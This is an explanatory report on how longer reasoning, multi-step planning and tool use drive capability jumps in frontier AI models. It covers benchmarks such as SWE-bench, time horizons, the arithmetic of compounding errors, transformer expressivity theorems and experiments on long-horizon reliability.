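# Capability Jumps in Frontier AI Models: Longer Reasoning, Multi-Step Planning and Tool Use

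## What separates a capability jump from a skill gain

Large language models produce text, including computer code, by continuing the text they receive. Some new models do familiar tasks slightly better than earlier ones, while others complete kinds of work that earlier models could almost never finish.

Software is a good example of the contrast. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a test in which a model writes one standalone Python function from each short description. A function counts as correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small programs that run it and check its output. A model that gets 85 out of 100 functions right, where its predecessor got 80, is slightly better at writing functions.

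*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set a much larger task. It collected 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 public Python projects, mostly bugs or feature requests. The model gets the report, which averages about 195 words, and the whole codebase, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. It has to find the few lines that need to change, about 33 in the average human fix. A fix counts only if the tests that failed because of the problem now pass and the other tests still pass. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

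A programmer repairing such a fault has to reproduce it, find the code responsible, look up what else depends on that code, write the change and test it. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tools for automated repair by much the same stages. Most stages need the result of the one before, so a model can write excellent functions and still fail at repair because it never finds the right file or never checks whether its change broke something else.

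A model release can bring a skill gain, a capability jump or both. A *skill gain* is higher accuracy, speed or quality on tasks that earlier models could already do. A *capability jump* lets a model complete kinds of tasks that earlier models almost never completed.

### How a model writes, reasons and acts

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this to produce even a whole essay. The computation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Every token gets roughly the same amount of computation, however hard the question.

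That makes the text useful as working space. A model that must multiply 17 by 24 and answer at once has to reach 408 in the computation behind the first token or two. If it can first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, it only has to read those results back and add them. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. At first, users had to ask for it with instructions like "think step by step". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison traces that trick to a May 2022 paper and describes OpenAI's o1 as a specialised extension of it.

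o1 is a reasoning model: its developer trained it, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning a model attempts many problems, and training adjusts its weights so that the kinds of output that earned a reward become likelier. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits this training with teaching o1 to use its chain of thought productively. The method suits verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check automatically, such as code with tests or a sum with a known answer. Long chains cost more inference compute, the computation that goes into using a model as opposed to training it.

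On its own, a model can only produce text. A tool call is text in an agreed format that names a program and gives it some input, such as an instruction to run all the tests in a folder. The software around the model, called its scaffold or harness, detects the call, runs the program and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which covers the research group's own runs on a human-checked subset of the codebase problems, describes a fairly simple scaffold. The model has a command line and two tools for editing files. After each action, it receives the output and a reminder of how many tokens it has left, then takes the next action.

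A model in such a loop, choosing each action based on the result of the last, is an agent. Willison gathered 211 definitions of the word from other people before settling on a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system a workflow if a programmer has fixed the order of model calls in advance, for example to write an outline, check it, and then write the document. In an agent, the model directs the process. Multi-step planning therefore matters most in agents, because the model has to break up the job itself and change the plan when a test fails or a file doesn't exist. Anthropic stresses that an agent needs real results from its environment at every step to judge its progress, and warns that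 errors can compound over a long run.

The usual measure of how long a task an agent can complete is its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, in human expert working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research group in Berkeley, gets most of these lengths by timing skilled people on the same tasks. The time horizon measures task difficulty and has little to do with how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

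### From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before reasoning models existed. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) dates the announcement of OpenAI's o1 and its early public version to September 2024, and the full model to December. OpenAI released more reasoning models in early 2025, including o3 and o4-mini, and nearly every other major lab had its own by the end of that year, as Willison (2025) noted in *2025*. Coding agents arrived close together. In *The three generations of AI coding tools*, Filev (2025) dates OpenAI's Codex agent to 16 May 2025 and Anthropic's Claude 4, with an upgrade to its Claude Code agent, to 22 May. GPT-5 came out in August. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models in November, and in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) counted five changes that month in which model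 people called the best. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later in the year. A chart of leading models by Globaia ends in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2.

### Three questions about a gain

Plenty of gains over those years look like jumps. To tell whether one is a jump, and whether longer reasoning, planning and tools had anything to do with it, one has to ask:

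1. Are the tasks newly within reach?
2. Is the gain larger than the earlier trend predicts?
3. Does it vanish without long reasoning, tools or repeated action?

Determining whether a model can complete tasks that were previously out of reach requires results for each task, not just an average score. If the average rises from 60% to 70%, the model may be getting the same tasks right more reliably, or it may be completing tasks that no earlier model ever completed and that make up a tenth of the total.

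Whether a result counts as a capability jump or a skill gain also depends on the earlier model used for comparison. GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems, GPT-J, another model of the time, solved 11.4%, and OpenAI's original Codex model from 2021 solved 28.8%. The Codex result is a jump compared with GPT-3 but looks more like a skill gain compared with GPT-J.

Measured capability also depends on the number of attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@100 is about 87%. Whether the task was ever out of that model's reach depends on whether anyone would run it 100 times and could pick out a correct attempt.

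Leaked answers can make a model appear to have a new capability when it doesn't. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a particular new parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned the parameter anyway, apparently from the project's later release notes, which had been in its training data. Flawed tests and task descriptions can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

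Whether a gain beats the earlier trend is a separate question, and answering it requires a forecast made from earlier models. If the time horizon grows at a steady rate, models become able to do longer tasks at the predicted pace. Each of those tasks looks like a breakthrough to the people who do that work, even though progress is still on trend.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) did not separate an ability's novelty from its unpredictability. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and inferred that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They also compared models of different sizes, whereas o1's developers credited its gains to a new kind of training.

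A break can be a one-off rise or a steeper slope afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for both in four measures of progress and found that both occurred in three of them when reasoning models arrived. One of the three was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that Epoch AI estimates statistically from its results on many benchmarks.

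The question about taking things away is the hardest to answer because so much changed at once. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues tested models without a loop. A search program picked out some files, and the model wrote its fix without running anything. Claude 2 solved only 4.8% of the problems even when it received the files that the human programmers had edited, so finding the right files was not the whole difficulty. By February 2026, the best score on the human-checked subset was 80.9%. In between, models had improved, agents had replaced single answers, and reviewers had removed many faulty problems, so the two scores alone do not show how much each change contributed.

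An experiment can better distinguish a capability jump from a skill gain. Researchers first make the newer model answer immediately, with no chain of thought or tools. (A model's time horizon under these conditions is its no-reasoning time horizon.) If the gain remains, better single-step skill explains it. If the gain disappears, reasoning or tools were necessary but may not have been enough. To check, researchers give the older model the same scaffold and the same room to reason. If it still fails, the gain also required better skills.

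Dates are a poor substitute for that experiment because, as Epoch AI points out, reasoning models, more inference compute and heavier use of reinforcement learning all arrived within a few months of each other. Epoch AI found no speed-up on its fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. This fits the idea that the speed-up on the other measures depended on tools and repeated action. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a speed-up there.

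The answers to these questions can differ. The 2021 Codex could solve tasks that GPT-3 had never solved, but this came from further training on public code, without tools or long reasoning, so it was a different kind of jump. A task that comes within reach exactly when expected from the trend may still depend entirely on tools. Records of single tasks and observation of real work are evidence about what is within reach, fitted curves about the trend, and controlled experiments about what happens without reasoning or tools, so the later sections are organized by type of evidence.

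### Hard cases

A model's score can rise without any change to its weights. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for the codebase problems, ran key models again, and saw their scores improve significantly. Anthropic gives a smaller example from its own agent for the same problems. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after the agent moved out of the main folder. Anthropic changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped.

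A gain like this belongs to the agent, meaning the model and scaffold together. It can be a capability jump for the agent if the agent now finishes kinds of task that it almost never finished before, though the jump would depend on the scaffold. But some of these gains only correct a bad measurement. Giving a model a command line for the first time adds to what it can do, while repairing a tool that kept causing it to fail mostly shows what it could already do. Epoch AI changed three things together, so its higher scores could come from either kind of change. METR tries to make the repairs before the real run by picking a scaffold for each model on a small practice set and fixing spurious failures there. The safest comparison between two models uses the same scaffold for both.

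A score that gradually rises past a pass mark is harder to classify. If the mark is arbitrary, such as 70% on an exam, then moving from 69% to 71% is a skill gain. Other pass marks are part of the task. On SWE-bench, a repair that passes nine tests out of ten scores zero, and the project's owner would probably reject it too. Steady improvement can then appear as a sudden success. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent when it looks abrupt on a pass-or-fail measure and smooth on a finer one. Under the definition here, it can count as a jump because the definition depends on finished tasks, though someone tracking the finer measure might have predicted it.

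Willison wrote that in November 2025 coding agents went "from often-work to mostly-work", good enough for daily use without constant repairs. On tasks where agents already often worked, that is a skill gain. Willison (2026) also had the sense that these incrementally better models had crossed an "invisible capability line", past which much harder coding problems opened up. Both descriptions can be right, because errors compound over the many steps of a long project. A modest rise in per-step accuracy, the probability of getting one step right, is a skill gain on each step, but it can produce a capability jump by turning a project that almost always failed into one that usually works.

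The evidence for that crossing is thin, though. *Among the Agents*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, lists its writer's work with coding agents over a month in the winter of 2025–26, including replicating three machine-learning papers and building a model to predict US corn yields. It shows how wide a range of work people had begun to hand over, but it doesn't report trying the same projects with the previous year's models. Willison has quietly retired quite a few of the projects he started that winter.

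If a new model does what the old one did for a tenth of the price, models can finish the same set of tasks as before, so there is no jump. The lower price may still matter a lot on a fixed budget. Ten attempts for the price of one raise the success rate of the 2% model from earlier to about 18%, provided that something like a test suite can pick out the right attempt. Cheaper tokens also buy longer reasoning. Comparisons should therefore hold cost equal where possible. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* does this for SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test of codebase work, and finds a large improvement that remains after controlling for cost, with Mythos ahead at every price. This could still be a skill gain, since a higher score at equal cost does not show which tasks are new.

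One hard case METR considers in measuring task length is solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems in a row. This would take a person 1,000 hours, but METR counts it as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people, or 1,000 copies of a model, could each take one problem and finish in an hour. Searching a 10-million-word text for a few stray facts doesn't count as a long task either, since the text can also be divided up. A model that solves all 1,000 problems overnight is fast and can keep working for hours, but this doesn't show that it can do a task longer than an hour.

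METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Adding workers helps much less with such a task, because each fix depends on the results of the earlier ones.

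## What theory predicts about long tasks and long reasoning

When each fix in a debugging job depends on the previous one, a single uncorrected mistake makes the whole job fail. Basic probability shows how quickly that risk grows with the number of steps, and how much a small improvement at each step can reduce it. Computer scientists have also proved a good deal about a separate question, which is why some problems need written intermediate steps.

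### How small errors add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from two simplifying assumptions. The model has the same probability *p* of getting each step right, whatever happened before, and it never corrects a mistake, so a single error makes the task fail. Because independent probabilities multiply, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ.

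To find the longest task the model can finish at a chosen success rate *s*, set *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides. That gives *n* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and therefore:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Now compare a model that gets 99% of steps right with one that gets 99.9% right.

| Steps in the task | Success rate at *p* = 0.99 | Success rate at *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
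| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

At a 50% success rate, the first model can complete tasks of about 69 steps and the second about 693. The difference between them is an ordinary skill gain on 10-step tasks but a capability jump on 500-step tasks, which the first model almost never finishes and the second usually does. The second model makes fewer mistakes but has no ability that the first lacks.

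A short test could fail to show this at all. On 100 separate one-step questions, the weaker model has a 37% chance of a perfect score, so the two models could easily get the same score.

The effect is this large only when accuracy is already high. Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 90% increases the 50% length only from about 3 steps to about 7. When accuracy is close to 100%, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.1% adds about 8 steps, while going from 99.8% to 99.9% adds almost 350.

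Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how progress can seem to slow on short tests while continuing on long tasks. Suppose the 50% length starts at one step and doubles with every new model. Per-step accuracy must then rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The last few improvements would look trivial on a chart, but each doubles the length of task the model can finish.

The same arithmetic shows that success on a task can jump without a break in the earlier trend. If the task length that models complete half the time doubles with each new model, starting at 69 steps, their success rates on the 500-step task are 0.7%, 8%, 28%, 53% and 73%. The error rate has only kept halving over those releases. Compounding alone can't explain why time horizons would start growing faster, because the error rate would have to start falling faster too.

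In the formula, planning affects *n*, the number of steps. Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. If the 99% model finds a way to do the 500-step job in 250 steps, its chance of finishing rises from 0.7% to 8%. Halving its error rate instead would have the same effect.

### Fewer errors or better repairs?

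Real agents correct some of their mistakes. Suppose the 99% model catches and fully repairs nine errors in ten. It makes an error on one step in 100 and leaves one in ten of those errors unrepaired, which is one unrepaired error per 1,000 steps. Its success rate then matches that of the 99.9% model that never repairs anything, at every task length. In general, if a model repairs a share *r* of its errors, its effective failure rate per step is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

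Success rates alone therefore can't show whether a new model takes better steps or is better at fixing bad ones, but transcripts can. Over 500 steps, the 99% model makes about five mistakes and needs extra steps to undo them, while the 99.9% model makes none in most runs. The difference affects how much credit longer reasoning and tools deserve, because checking work takes extra text and often a tool such as a test suite. If all the repairs depend on those, the 99% model falls back to its 69 steps without them, while the 99.9% model keeps its 693.

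One small model recovered from far fewer than nine in ten of its errors. In a preliminary experiment, *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked the errors in each transcript and judged whether the agent later recovered from them. Qwen3-8B recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps, and it recovered from every error in about 14% of the runs that contained any. In the formula, a 19% recovery rate would raise the 99% model's 50% length only from 69 steps to about 85. This result is weak evidence about the best current models, which may do much better.

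The scaffold can also help the agent recover from errors. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentRewind* that an early error can spread through both the agent's text and whatever the agent is working on, and that later actions may not be able to reverse it. Their software saves matching checkpoints of the two, so the agent can return to an earlier state and continue with information from the failed attempt. This can raise *r* without changing the model.

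### When the assumptions fail

The weakest of the assumptions is that errors are independent. A model that averages five errors per 500-step run has the same 99% per-step accuracy as before. If its errors are independent, it finishes 0.7% of its runs. But if nine runs in ten have no errors and the tenth has 50, it finishes 90% of them with the same average accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that real failures look more like the second case. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks. One example is Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it went badly wrong and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to the model running out of room for text, so a shortage of memory probably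 doesn't explain them. Chen and colleagues also describe work on coding agents that found measurable warning signs before a run failed, which shouldn't happen if each step's chance of failure is independent of the steps before it. They call independent compounding "a useful null model", meaning a baseline to compare real results against, and say nobody has confirmed it as a law.

Accuracy can also change during a run. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without long reasoning make more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes are in the text. This doesn't affect the formula if any error fails the whole run, because the run has already failed by then. It matters when recovery is possible, since each uncorrected mistake makes the next one more likely.

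Steps also differ in difficulty. The chance of finishing is the product of the step accuracies, so one very hard step can lower it more than all the others combined. If 499 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one, perhaps finding the real cause of a bug, succeeds 10% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 6% of the time. Perfecting all the easy steps would only raise that to 10%, whereas getting the hard step right 90% of the time would raise it to about 55%. That capability jump would come from one improved skill and have little to do with steadiness over long runs.

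Tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty. If a model gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 99% on the other half, it finishes 31% of 500-step tasks and 18% of 1,000-step tasks. A single value of *p* fitted to the first figure would predict 9% for the second. A mix of easy and hard tasks therefore makes success fall more slowly with length than the formula predicts. This is one way real results could depart from the constant failure rate that the philosopher Toby Ord has proposed for agents.

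Many errors, such as a badly named variable in a working program, don't make a task fail even if nobody fixes them. If a 500-step task can still succeed with up to five errors, the 99% model finishes it about 62% of the time instead of 0.7%. The formula only covers errors that make the task fail, so an error rate counted from transcripts, like the one in *ReflectPO*, can't be used in it directly.

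There is also no obvious unit for a step. Fixing a bug, for example, doesn't divide naturally into 500 equal parts. If the failure rate is constant, the choice of unit doesn't change the prediction, because ten small steps at 99.9% are equivalent to one large step at about 99%. But nobody can look up *p* for real work and calculate the time horizon from it, so people have to infer *p* from measured success rates.

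### Why some problems need written steps

Compounding explains why long work is hard even if every step is easy, but a model needs to write its steps down because of how a single pass through it works.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time. A mechanism called attention brings information from other positions into each position, and a small network then processes the result at each position separately. The number of layers, called the depth, does not change with the length of the input, so a longer text gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

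Take five cups in a row, labelled ABCDE, and a list of instructions for rearranging them:

- Swap the first two cups: BACDE.
- Move the last cup to the front: EBACD.
- Swap the second and fifth cups: EDACB.

Someone who writes down the order after each move needs only the latest line and the next instruction, whether the list has 3 moves or 3,000. If they had to give the final order straight away, they would have to combine all the moves at once.

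One shortcut is to merge moves 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, and at the same time merge 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on, then keep merging the results in pairs until one is left. A thousand moves take about ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, so unless there is a faster shortcut, a model with a fixed number of layers will fail on a long enough list.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this problem, which mathematicians call composing permutations of five objects. Models that had to answer at once mostly got about 20% right, no better than picking one of the five objects at random. Models that wrote out the intermediate orders solved it. To test whether the written orders helped just by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers also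 trained models to predict the intermediate orders without feeding them back in. Those models didn't solve it, so the benefit here depended on the model reading its own results back. The second kind of training was enough for adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, a problem that is easy to do in parallel, on lists of reasonable length.

### What a transformer can compute with a given number of steps

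The same limit applies to familiar mathematics. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and sets of linear equations, with every number replaced by its remainder modulo a prime so that it fits into one token. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth can't give the answers directly for all problem lengths unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length. The proof assumes a widely believed but unproven conjecture about circuits.

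They then constructed transformers that do solve these problems by writing out the working, with five layers for the expressions and four for the equations. These models don't have to get bigger as the problems get longer. The problems are difficult because too much of the arithmetic has to happen in order, not because of the total amount. Each line the model writes is fed back into the first layer, so the "effective depth" grows with the length of the working. The same approach covers dynamic programming, a general method that solves a large problem by building up from smaller versions of it.

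Li and colleagues show that a transformer of fixed depth can carry out any logic circuit with *T* gates if it writes *T* steps, working out one gate per step and writing down the result. They use this to explain why, in an earlier prompting experiment, a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly. The dots gave the model more tokens but no intermediate results to read back.

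In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it takes on an input of *n* tokens.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve | Whether most of *n* bits are 1 |
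| About log *n* | Little or nothing more | Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no problem where these steps help |
| In proportion to *n* | At least everything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading of the input | The final order of the five cups |
| In proportion to *n*² | Some problems that need more memory than that | Whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
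| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the class P, the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time | Solving linear equations |

Li and colleagues explain why a few steps don't help, as the second row shows. Ten written tokens that can each be 0 or 1 allow only 1,024 different scratchpads. A parallel circuit can try all of them at once and keep the consistent one, without having to write the tokens in order. With a thousand such tokens, there are far too many scratchpads to try.

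In these results, the number of steps works like running time. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing *t* tokens. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited, even when they use the softmax attention found in real models.

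Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the model rescales its internal numbers when they show what transformers can do with a linear or polynomial number of steps. The claims that a single pass is not enough mostly rest on conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved that TC⁰ and P are different classes. If they are the same, fixed-depth circuits could solve every problem in P, though few computer scientists expect this.

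### What the theorems leave open about trained models

The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't give the length at which any particular model fails. The pairing shortcut needs about ten rounds for a thousand moves and twenty for a million, so a model with a hundred layers might in principle have enough layers for very long lists. A deeper or better-trained model can also do more in one pass, so the theorems are consistent with no-reasoning time horizons that rise from one model to the next.

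The results also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what a transformer can do in one pass with how trained models behaved on 19 tasks. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, is in TC⁰, so a transformer should be able to solve it in a single pass. Yet on strings of eight bits, small transformers got only 50% to 59% of their own training examples right. Some of the seven theories predicted this failure, but probably for the wrong reason. They imply that no transformer of the kind they describe can represent the solution, while Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure to training.

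With reasoning switched off, the five large language models that Altabaa and colleagues tested reliably solved only tasks that amount to spotting one item in a list. On longer inputs, they failed to identify which of two symbols was more common or to find the item at a given position, although small transformers trained on those tasks had learned both. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested.

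Finding a majority or looking up an item doesn't need a long chain of dependent operations, and GPT-5 with reasoning could do both. So written steps must help in some way besides adding depth, perhaps by breaking an unfamiliar task into operations that the model has practised. If a gain vanishes when researchers remove the chain of thought, the model needed to write, but a single pass may still have been able to handle the task in principle.

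The theorems also assume that every written step is correct. Real models make mistakes, and these compound over a chain of thought as they do over a series of actions. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a chain of 10,000 dependent steps has about one chance in 22,000 of containing no errors. Longer reasoning should therefore help most with models that already make very few errors per step or that check their work as they go, and it could do almost nothing for a weak model.

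The theorems don't establish how much real work is serial in this sense. An agent's actions also count as written steps, so an agent that skips its chain of thought but takes 200 actions, reading the result each time, still does a long serial computation. The no-reasoning time horizon avoids this problem because it also excludes tools.

### What tools add in principle

Even if written steps are enough to solve everything in P, a reasoning model may still need a calculator, because writing out the steps can take too many tokens. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) compare a short program that checks every number up to 10 million with a model that writes out each check in words. The program takes a few dozen tokens, while the written version takes millions of steps. They prove that for any token limit, some problems can be solved within the limit by using a program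 but not by working through them in text.

The saving is smaller if the data has to pass through the model. One of their examples is a set of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which a single call to a numerical library can solve. But the table of coefficients has a million entries, and most of the saving is lost if the model has to type them into the program. The argument works best when the data is in a file that the program can open directly, as it usually is in software work.

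Lin and Xu have another proof, which holds however long the model reasons. Suppose a solution requires the output of a black box that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new input, and the same string whenever the input is repeated. A model that can query the box gets the string, while one that can't has to guess, with a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of being right. The box represents a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data into a short code. This somewhat overstates the advantage of tools, because real hash functions are published algorithms that a model could work through step by step, however slowly. The proof applies better to facts that no amount of reasoning can reveal, such as what is in a file the model hasn't opened, or which test will fail when the program runs.

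Programs also reduce compounding errors, because they replace a long series of fallible steps with one or two. If each addition counts as a step, the 99% model has almost no chance of correctly adding 1,000 numbers without running code. If it writes a correct one-line program instead, the length of the list stops mattering. Sinha and colleagues describe this as moving execution from probabilistic models to reliable programs. They caution that a lot of reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a program, and that choosing and calling the right tool is itself a step that can go wrong.

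Tools can also supply memory. The theorems about long chains assume that the model can look back at everything it has written. Real models can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. When the chain outgrows the window, the model can no longer see its early steps. A model that can save notes to a file and read them back later avoids this problem. Merrill and Sabharwal mention an earlier result of this kind by Schuurmans, in which a transformer is given an external memory.

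The model or its scaffold still has to select what to keep. Many scaffolds summarise older text to save space. Chen and colleagues describe research showing that this can silently delete safety constraints given at the start of a task, because a summary written to help with the current work can leave out a rule that hasn't come up lately.

Tools also give feedback, and recovery depends heavily on it because a model has to detect an error before it can repair it. Suppose the 99% model detects 95% of its errors and repairs 95% of those. Its 50% length rises from 69 steps to about 710. If it detects only half of its errors, the length is about 132 steps. Chen and colleagues report that models' attempts to correct themselves don't reliably improve their reasoning without an outside check. A compiler or test suite provides such a check for the faults it covers.

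This makes feedback more useful in some jobs than in others. A coding agent can run the tests after every change and go back to the last version that worked. An agent that negotiates by email may not find out about a mistake for days, and restoring an earlier checkpoint would not unsend the message.

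## Experiments that change how long a model reasons

If written steps matter as much as the theory suggests, a model should do much worse on long chains of dependent steps when it has to answer straight away. Researchers can test this by giving the same model the same task and changing only how much it writes.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt includes a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the researchers name a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. If the total is 12 and the dictionary gives −40 for "river", the answer is −28. The researchers' words give the model the whole plan, so a wrong total means it failed to carry that plan out.

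The first experiment tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, and allowed no written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have had a 50% chance of getting through about 69 turns.

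Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, even though most of the smaller ones could already do a single step nearly perfectly. Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, since the dictionary was in the prompt. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may contain several internal routes to the same answer, which would average out some errors. But combining several answers from one model didn't produce a similar gain.

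Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong. To test whether the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it caused the decline, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors.

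They call this second effect self-conditioning. For a language model, the likeliest continuation of a page of bad sums may be another bad sum.

Increasing model size fixed the problem with length. Given a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed almost perfect for 100 turns, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. Thinking fixed this second problem in the Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong.

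In another version of the task, the model receives many words at once and must give the total in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words each model could add with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Written reasoning | Words added in one answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | Fewer than 4 |
| Kimi K2 | No | 6 at most |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
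| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 is a capability jump on this task. R1 is the thinking version of V3, but it also had extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written reasoning. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 is nearly as large in proportion, and both models reason. If errors were independent and uncorrected, GPT-5's result would require a failure rate of about one step in 10,000, against one in 540 for Gemini. Models could do long sums once they had room to reason, but how far they got depended on how reliably they reasoned.

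Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in principle add up a list in parallel. The direct-answer models failed at this, but the theorems don't show that it is impossible, so their scores could rise with suitable training. The task also excludes the obvious solution, a one-line program, and real work can go wrong in many more ways than misreading a dictionary. However, the researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including the web-shopping simulation WebShop, so the effect isn't limited to addition.

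### Do the newest models still lose track?

Nobody seems to have published the same experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), tests the Qwen3 models again with a different method. It scores the parts of each turn separately and compares the inserted records with irrelevant text, which is a better check on whether the harm comes from the content or just the length. It also has the model keep an explicit written counter, which stayed correct. In a related test by Pai and Xian, which carried a state through 196 dependent tool calls, the models had to track the round number without writing it down and made errors, as expected if writing saves the model from reconstructing its position every time.

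The evidence for frontier models is less direct. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D scenes in which one event must set off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's scores on 13-step scenes were about a fifth of its scores on short ones. Claude Fable 5.1's scores dropped sharply at around five steps, though they declined more gradually when it ran inside Anthropic's Claude Code agent. So the best models of 2026 can still do much worse as a task gets longer. But longer scenes are also harder to design, so these scores reflect both planning and execution and can't show whether self-conditioning has gone away.

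### What models can do without reasoning

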